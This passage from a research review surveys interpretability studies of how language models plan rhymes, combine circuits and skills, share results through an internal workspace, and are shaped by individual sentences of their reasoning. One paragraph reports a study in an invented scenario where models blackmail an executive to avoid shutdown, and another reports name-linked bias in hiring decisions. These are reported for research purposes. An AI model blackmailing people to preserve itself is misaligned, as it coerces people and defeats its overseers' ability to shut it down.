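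Both results could be right, because the tests measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen left in place the first line and the steering, whose influence on the rhyme could hide a small contribution from the middle of the line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes their test more sensitive, but it also detects preparation that starts late in the line. For example, "in the" makes "night" likely, and a model could start that phrase only two words before the rhyme. Subject matter could also contribute to the result, because first lines that end in "night" may often be about darkness, and a steering vector averaged from them could carry the topic as well as the sound.

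Hanna and Ameisen found direct evidence of such short-range planning. In a small minority of Qwen-3 couplets, features for a particular word were active shortly before it appeared, for example before the phrase "in the night". When they used these features to steer the openings of simple stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to accommodate the word, such as "had a recurring dream".

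The timing was similar in Gemma 2 9B. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme into the second line, and copying just these heads' activations from a steered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually influenced the next word only near the end of the second line.

Open models also seem to represent a sound more than a particular word. Maar and colleagues used steering to try to make a line end in "night" rather than "light", or the reverse. On the prompt they tested, this changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Planning only the sound does little to help a model write the middle of a line, since "night", "kite" and "polite" need quite different words before them. Claude could write "like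 a starving" because it had already planned the word "rabbit", not just a sound that rhymes with "grab it".

### Size, method and definition

| Question | What the studies found | What may explain the differences |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use rhyme information from the end of the first line? | Yes, in most open models that Maar and colleagues, Hanna and Ameisen and Ma and Rui tested; Jacopin's injected features worked only next to the rhyme | Method: the injected features may not match how the model stores the rhyme |
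| Does the line break control the rhyme? | Yes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B; little or no effect in the other models tested there | Partly size, but architecture or training must matter too |
| Does the model choose a particular word in advance? | Lindsey and colleagues found such words in about half of Claude's poems; the evidence in open models is weaker | Possibly size, and possibly the quality of the features |
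| Do earlier words prepare for the rhyme? | Yes in Claude's examples and by Maar and colleagues' test; hardly by Hanna and Ameisen's | Definition: whether preparation in the last few words counts |

The studies agree most about the role of the line break. Maar et al. and Ma and Rui used different prompts and methods, and both groups found that the line break controls the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B but not in Qwen3 32B. Jacopin's patching result for a small Gemma model is consistent with these findings.

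Size explains some of this, because the effect is absent in Gemma-3 at 12 billion parameters and strong at 27 billion. But Gemma 2 shows it at 9 billion, and Llama-3.1 doesn't at 70 billion. Size alone therefore doesn't give a model this mechanism, and nobody has yet identified what else it needs.

Differences in method make it hard to compare models precisely. Jacopin repeated Maar and colleagues' steering on three of their models. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering halved the share of lines that rhymed, from 60% to 30%, as in the original study, but in Gemma 2 2B it raised that share by 20 percentage points. The length of the steering vector ranged from 4.0 in one model to 116.1 in another, so multiplying every vector by 1.5 does not steer every model equally strongly.

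Whether small models plan depends on the definition. Models with 1 billion parameters plan if planning only requires that steering the first line's last word redirects the rhyme and that the second line makes the rhyme somewhat more likely. People usually mean something closer to choosing an ending before starting the line and then writing towards it, and the evidence for that comes mainly from Claude.

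The results count against a broad version of the transfer premise. Qwen-3 14B has features for "accountant" that help it choose "an", yet it rarely prepares for a rhyme more than a few words ahead. Someone who had studied only its choice between "a" and "an" and concluded that it plans would have been wrong about its couplets. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carry the rhyme also contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn planning piecemeal, wherever it reduces the loss enough to be worthwhile. Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning, because it supplies the correct "an" before the model has to predict "accountant", even if the model would have written "a". Nagarajan and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the difficulty of their sibling task.

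### Rhyme and sense in the same line

Rhyme is one of the easiest parts of verse to score, but the score can't be used to distinguish a model that plans from one that improvises, since both can find a rhyme. Scored with a pronouncing dictionary, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" would get the same mark as "He went outside and bought a rabbit". Claude's "rabbit" works because it sounds like "grab it" and because rabbits are supposed to like carrots, and Claude had the word in place early enough to lead up to it with a comparison. Lindsey and colleagues found this by looking at the word "like", which a rhyme score ignores.

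The injections also show that a line can lead grammatically into its last word and still be a poor line. In a poem about a bot named Claude whose responses were never flawed, injecting "green" produced "who tried to be helpful and green". The adjective fits the grammar, but the line neither rhymes nor makes much sense.

A better test would score rhyme and sense together. Researchers could suppress "rabbit" at the line break in one set of couplets. In another set, they could leave the plan alone but block "rabbit" at the last word. In the first set, the model has the whole line to prepare for "habit". In the second, it has already written "His hunger was like a starving" and has to find another rhyme that fits. If planning helps the model write lines that both rhyme and make sense, readers who don't know which set a line came from should find that the first set makes more sense, even if both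 sets rhyme equally often.

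## Whether accounts of the parts predict the whole

If the recomposition premise is true, researchers could predict what a model writes when a task requires it to recall rivers, find rhymes and plan the end of a line, provided they knew how it does each of these and how the parts fit together. The studies that come closest to testing this use tasks much simpler than writing verse.

### What would count as a prediction

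In a fair test, researchers would find each mechanism on prompts that need only one sub-skill. They would then write down what the model will do on new text that needs several, including the mistakes it will make. These predictions have to come from their account of the mechanisms alone, because running the model would predict its output perfectly.

They also have to beat a baseline that ignores mechanisms, because behaviour alone can predict a lot. If a model names the right river in 90% of factual prompts and rhymes in 80% of couplets, anyone can multiply the two and guess that 72% of couplets about rivers will do both. An account of the mechanisms should do better, for example by identifying the couplets that will fail. One way to measure the improvement over *n* new texts is

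*G* = (1/*n*) Σ [ln *q*(*y*<sub>i</sub>) − ln *b*(*y*<sub>i</sub>)],

where *y*<sub>i</sub> is what the model did on text *i*, *q* is the probability that the account gave to that outcome in advance, and *b* is the probability that the baseline gave it. If the account says 0.9 where the baseline says 0.72, it gains 0.22 when the couplet succeeds and loses 1.03 when it fails. A positive *G* therefore requires the account to be right about particular texts, not just confident.

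Two earlier results meet part of this standard. Tang and colleagues' removal tag predicted errors that the usual test had not revealed, but it was a single mechanism. Minniti and colleagues combined 13 candidate quanta in a substitute model, but they had extracted all 13 from the task that the model then performed.

### Joining circuits for editing strings

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) asked whether circuits found separately can work together in *Circuit Compositions*. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to carry out ten operations on strings of symbols. Given A B C D, for example, "echo" repeats the last symbol (A B C D D), "repeat" writes the string twice and "reverse" gives D C B A. "Swap" exchanges the first and last symbols (D B C A), and "shift" moves the first symbol to the end (B C D A). Four take two strings and either join them or delete one.

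To find a circuit, the researchers gave every neuron output *z*<sub>i</sub> in the attention and MLP layers a number *m*<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, and replaced the output with

*m*<sub>i</sub>*z*<sub>i</sub> + (1 − *m*<sub>i</sub>)*z̄*<sub>i</sub>,

where *z̄*<sub>i</sub> is the neuron's average on that operation. They adjusted the numbers to keep the model's answers the same while making the sum of all the *m*<sub>i</sub> as small as possible, and gradually forced each one to 0 or 1. The circuit consists of the neurons that end at 1. The smallest circuit, for copying a string, kept 13% of the activations, and the largest kept 39%.

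Each circuit performed its own operation well, but could not always perform related ones. Repeating a string means copying it twice, and the repeat circuit could copy with 90% accuracy, but the copy circuit could not repeat at all. Shared components were also a poor guide to shared abilities. For any two of the circuits for reverse, swap and shift, the smaller shared about 60% of its neurons with the larger, yet their accuracy on each other's operations was between 0% and 27%.

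The researchers then joined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either. The accuracies were:

| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse | Swap | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% | 21% | 1% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| Repeat and reverse joined | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Swap | 65% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 94% | 7% |
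| Swap and reverse joined | 57% | 2% | 0% | 45% | 60% | 33% |

Joining the repeat and reverse circuits produced a circuit that could echo, which neither could do alone. Mondorf and colleagues take such gains as a sign of some modularity. But someone who knew what each circuit did would not have predicted this gain, since nothing about repeating and reversing suggests echoing in particular. Doing one after the other turns A B C D into D C B A D C B A, which is not an echo.

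They also would not have predicted the loss in accuracy on reversing, which fell from 96% to 10% even though the joined circuit contains every neuron of the reverse circuit. The added neurons may have interfered, or the cause could be the average values used outside the circuit, which the researchers took from the first operation of each pair, here repeat. The researchers acknowledge that a circuit's behaviour depends on what it leaves out as well as what it includes. The reverse circuit may therefore work only when the rest of the network is in a particular state.

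The method recovered every neuron of the known circuits in models compiled with Tracr, but such models mostly lack interactions, so this test provides little evidence about joining circuits.

These comparisons also tested the joined circuits on single operations, although the model had learned to carry out several in a row. A closer test of recomposition would use an instruction such as "echo the reverse of A B C D", for which the answer is D C B A A. If the two circuits are reusable parts, joining them should be enough to produce that answer. A researcher could also predict the errors, such as D D C B A from a circuit that echoes before it reverses.

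### Whether complex skills contain simpler ones

A complex skill might instead contain a simpler one. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this in three skills of increasing complexity: using the previous token, induction (continuing a sequence that occurred earlier) and in-context learning (following a pattern set by examples in the prompt). There is good reason to expect some nesting, because an induction circuit needs information about previous tokens.

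An earlier version of the paper, *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (2024), describes the method in detail. The researchers divided each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 pieces that add up exactly to the layer's output. They then removed connections between pieces as long as the most likely next token stayed the same. They did this for more than 10,000 texts that use one of the skills, and for two altered versions of each text, one that no longer called for the skill and one that contained only the last token. They counted a chain of connections as a skill path if it often survived in the original text but in neither of the altered ones.

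The pieces add up exactly only because some of them are defined as whatever the others leave out. An MLP layer's response to two inputs together is not the sum of its responses to each. Suppose a neuron's output is the amount by which its input exceeds 3, and two attention heads each contribute 2. Neither head alone produces any output, but together they produce 1. Chen and colleagues put this difference into separate "compensation" pieces, in effect interaction terms. Their search removes connections between the other pieces, so the resulting paths leave out the interactions, which matter most for recomposition.

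The paths for using the previous token were mostly in the first few layers, those for induction extended to the middle of the network, and those for in-context learning reached nearly every layer. Induction had a reported overlap of 0.74 with the previous-token skill. In-context learning had an overlap of 0.81 with the previous-token skill and 0.63 with induction. Three earlier circuit-finding methods gave overlaps below 0.2 on the same skills. For comparison, the researchers included a task of judging which of two numbers is greater. It overlapped substantially with the previous-token skill (0.68), as they expected, but hardly at all with the other two.

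The overlaps are hard to interpret because they contradict the paper's definition of them, which is the share of the more complex skill's paths that also belong to the simpler one. A 74% overlap would mean that about 345 of the 466 induction paths also belong to the previous-token skill, which has only 325 paths. The figures may instead be shares of the simpler skill's paths, which would suit the argument better.

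The removal experiment doesn't settle the matter either. When the researchers removed the paths of any one skill, the model kept its original answer in at most 8% of cases, whichever skill the text needed. Nested skills could produce this result, because removing the paths for in-context learning would remove most of the previous-token paths too. General damage could also produce it. The researchers had already pruned the network to almost the smallest one that gave the right token, and removing 500 paths at random cut accuracy to between 18% and 30%. A more informative test would remove only the paths that in-context learning does not share with the previous-token skill, then check whether the simpler skill survives.

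Even a clear overlap would show only that two skills use some of the same connections. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift also overlapped substantially, yet they could barely perform one another's tasks. *Skill Path* is therefore suggestive evidence that simple skills recur inside complex ones in one small model, but it does not predict how the complex skills behave.

### Success at combined tasks

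Other researchers have examined only models' outputs to test whether the models can combine skills. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, asked questions that join two facts, such as which river runs through the capital of France. The compositionality gap is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer both parts separately. The gap was about 40% for the GPT-3 models and did not shrink as the models grew, because larger models improved at least as much on the single facts as on the joined questions.

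Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) designed a writing test called *Skill-Mix*. They randomly drew several skills, such as metaphor or a kind of reasoning, from a long list and asked a model to use all of them in a short text on a given topic. The number of possible combinations grows so quickly with the number of skills drawn that most cannot have appeared in the training data. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at once, which the researchers took as evidence that it was not just reproducing combinations it had seen.

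Training can also improve a model's ability to combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model a set of string functions separately. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned to solve combinations it had not practised, including longer chains, whereas ordinary training on the same problems did not produce this ability. Knowing the separate functions was evidently not enough to combine them well, so a list of the model's separate skills would have been a poor guide to its performance both before and after this training.

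None of this shows that the mechanisms for the separate skills combine. A model might answer the question about France from a memorised link between the country and the river, like the direct route from Dallas to Austin. It might also have a separate mechanism for a frequent combination of skills, as some of Minniti and colleagues' networks apparently did when composite tasks were common in training. A model that writes out its intermediate steps can combine two skills through the text, without a direct connection between their mechanisms.

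Failure is also ambiguous, because both mechanisms may work but the second stage of processing may finish before the first result arrives. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to find the intermediate result inside the model, change it, and see whether the rest of the computation changes accordingly.

### A shared workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that specialised brain processes place some of their results in a shared workspace, where many other processes can use them. A workspace in a language model would give its mechanisms a common format for exchanging results.

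The researchers looked for it with what they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, t′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, t</sub>,

where *h*<sub>ℓ, t</sub> is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token *t*, and *h*<sub>final, t′</sub> is its final state at the same token or a later one. The matrix describes how a small change in the middle of the model affects what it is disposed to write, on average over a thousand texts. Combining it with the step that computes logits gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary. Typically, about 25 of these directions are active at a time, and they account for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

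Swapping two of the directions changes the concept the model is working with. The direction for "spider" was active on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which never mentions spiders. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

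The new answer might have appeared because the direction for "ant" also contains some of the direction for "6". To check this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself. The concept swap had to come earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model evidently used the concept to work out the answer. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens at successively later layers.

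The experiment most relevant to recomposition tested whether different operations can use the same representation. The researchers made the same change, replacing "France" with "China", in prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, and the model answered correctly for China. They repeated this with four operations in each of four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

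Such a workspace would explain much of how mechanisms exchange results. The mechanism that finds the country does not need separate connections to the mechanisms for capitals and languages, because it can make "France" available to both. This is close to the arrangement that Simon's argument requires, in which parts affect one another mainly through their results. It also allows researchers to make specific predictions about what will happen if they change one result.

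The explanation is incomplete. The ordinary swap failed in 60% of the trials, mostly where the original concept was only weakly active, and it worked poorly for number words. The model may represent small numbers differently, or the lens may not capture that representation. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. The researchers say they have no evidence that the processing outside the workspace consists of separate modules. They have found a channel through which results can pass, but have not identified all the mechanisms that write to it or read from it.

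Much of what a model does when it writes may not depend on the workspace. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace and asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Only the first task depended on the swapped word, so a researcher who used that word to predict the continuation would have been wrong.

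Other parts of writing seem to depend on planning. After "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the plan, the line ended with "morning light", so the planned word also affected the word before it. In another experiment, they removed the ten most active word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. Grammar judgements and multiple-choice answers hardly changed, but the model's sonnets scored well below those by an intact Haiku 4.5. The lower score doesn't show whether the model lost its planned rhymes, its grasp of the subject or something else.

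In the same experiment, removing the directions did much less harm to the model's performance on school maths problems when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. This suggests that text can do some of what the workspace does, and the researchers think the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. An account of long reasoning therefore has to include the text the model writes as it reasons.

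### Reasoning without an answer key

Some studies take those sentences as the parts. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence in a model's reasoning affects its final answer. They cut the text just before the sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and did the same from just after it. The importance of sentence *S* is

*D*<sub>KL</sub>[*p*(answer without *S*) ‖ *p*(answer with *S*)],

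a measure of the difference between the two distributions of answers. For the version without *S*, they counted only continuations in which the model replaced it with a sentence of a different meaning.

On 20 solutions to hard maths problems, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more effect than those that carried out a calculation. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began with a plausible shortcut of counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence did not reveal this change, because the model had not yet done the calculation that sentence 13 led to.

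The method also works on questions that, unlike maths problems, have no right answer, as long as the outcomes can be classified. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used it to study decisions about whether to interview a job applicant. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open model, eight prompts for a mid-level IT job. The model's decisions varied on each prompt, with an average of 46% in favour of an interview. The researchers kept each résumé the same but changed the name to suggest a Black or White woman or man.

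For each résumé and name, the model wrote 500 pieces of reasoning. The researchers let it continue once from the start of every sentence, grouped the sentences for each résumé by meaning into 32 clusters, and calculated the effect of a cluster as

average of [*p*(yes, after the sentence) − *p*(yes, before it)].

A single continuation is weak evidence of a sentence's effect, but averaging over many similar sentences gives a usable estimate. A sentence calling the applicant overqualified was among those that most reduced the chance of an interview. Mentioning qualifications unrelated to the job, such as speaking two languages, often reduced it too.

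The researchers then compared the reasoning about Black women with that about White men. Sentences that favoured an interview tended to be somewhat more common for the Black women (a correlation of 0.25). In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision on average, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

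That percentage probably overstates how much the reasoning caused. The regression was based on which sentences appeared, not on what happened when the model continued without them. Macar and colleagues point out elsewhere in the paper that a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always comes with a refusal but hardly affects it, because the earlier text has already determined the outcome. If the regression included such sentences, they would account for much of the difference without having caused it. The resampled effects are better evidence, though they do not give a total.

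Measuring the effect of whole sentences captures an influence that a circuit for one token would miss. When a model writes "this role would be a step down", it has not yet given a decision, and the next token may be much the same whatever the name on the résumé. The remark matters because it makes other remarks more likely over the following paragraphs. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question, then copied its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more likely the model became to give the hinted answer, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The increase was usually gradual, so an account of any one sentence would have understated the bias.

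Self-repair also happens with sentences. After a researcher removes one, the model may express the same idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text before measuring the effect. They used an invented scenario in which models sometimes blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely affected the decision. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

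Artificial edits can also mislead. When the researchers inserted handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Equivalent sentences that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. A part taken from elsewhere may not work in a text that would not naturally contain it, much as the reverse circuit failed against the averages for another operation.

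These studies measure the effects of parts of a text rather than mechanisms inside the model, and the link between the two is still weak. Bogdan and colleagues found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often those containing plans, but how strongly these heads attended to a sentence correlated at only 0.22 with its measured effect on later sentences. The studies also did not use the effects of individual sentences to predict decisions on new problems. Researchers could try this with the résumés by adding up the effects of the sentences in a new piece of reasoning to predict the decision, and checking whether some pairs of sentences have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

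### A test on the couplet

The couplet about Ana can provide a stricter test, because recall and rhyme can favour the same word or different ones. The first line could be "On the ninth of May in Paris, in the rain, Ana hid the key" or "On the ninth of May in Paris, Ana hid the key in the rain". Both contain the same words, but "Seine" completes the rhyme only in the second. Changing Paris to London in each makes recall favour "Thames" instead, which gives four versions.

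Researchers would first study recall on plain factual prompts and rhyme on couplets that contain no rivers. They would settle their account of each mechanism, and of how the two are connected, before looking at the four versions. Suppose they find that the choice of city moves the logit of "Seine" minus the logit of "Thames" from −3 to 3, and that a rhyme adds 2 to the logit of the word that fits. The sum of these effects serves as the baseline, because adding them requires no knowledge of the mechanisms.

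Now suppose that the researchers' work inside the model suggests something different: the rhyme mechanism strengthens only words that recall already supports. The two sets of predictions for the second line, given that it reaches "she threw it in the" and continues with one of the two rivers, would be:

| City | First line ends in | Chance of "Seine" if the effects add up | Chance of "Seine" if rhyme depends on recall |
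|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | "key" | 95% | 95% |
| London | "key" | 5% | 5% |
| Paris | "rain" | 99% | 99% |
| London | "rain" | 27% | 5% |

The interaction term is 0 in the third column and −2 in the fourth. The predictions differ only for the last version. If the effects are additive, the model should put the wrong river in London more than a quarter of the time there to make the rhyme. With 400 samples that name one of the rivers, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the experiment could easily distinguish the two predictions.

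Next, the researchers would let the model write the whole second line. The model may then avoid the conflict, for example by having Ana drop the key down a drain. Comparing two logits would miss this solution, which a good poet might prefer. The researchers should therefore use the account to assign a probability in advance to each kind of line: the right river, the wrong river, another word that rhymes, or no rhyme. They would then sample several hundred lines for each version and calculate *G* against two baselines. The first would combine the frequencies measured separately for each sub-skill. The second would be a classifier, trained on many of the model's other couplets, that predicts the kind of line from the first line alone.

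Researchers should also disable the recall components, then the rhyme components, then both while the model writes. They should predict the result in each case beforehand, allowing for self-repair.

The last step is to test the account on cities that were not used to develop it. Cairo could be paired with a line ending in "smile", which rhymes with "Nile", and Cologne with a line ending in "wine", which rhymes with "Rhine". The researchers could measure recall and rhyme separately for these cities but could not revise their account of how the two combine. If the account beats both baselines for Paris and London but not for Cairo and Cologne, it has fitted the original examples without explaining how the model combines recall with rhyme.
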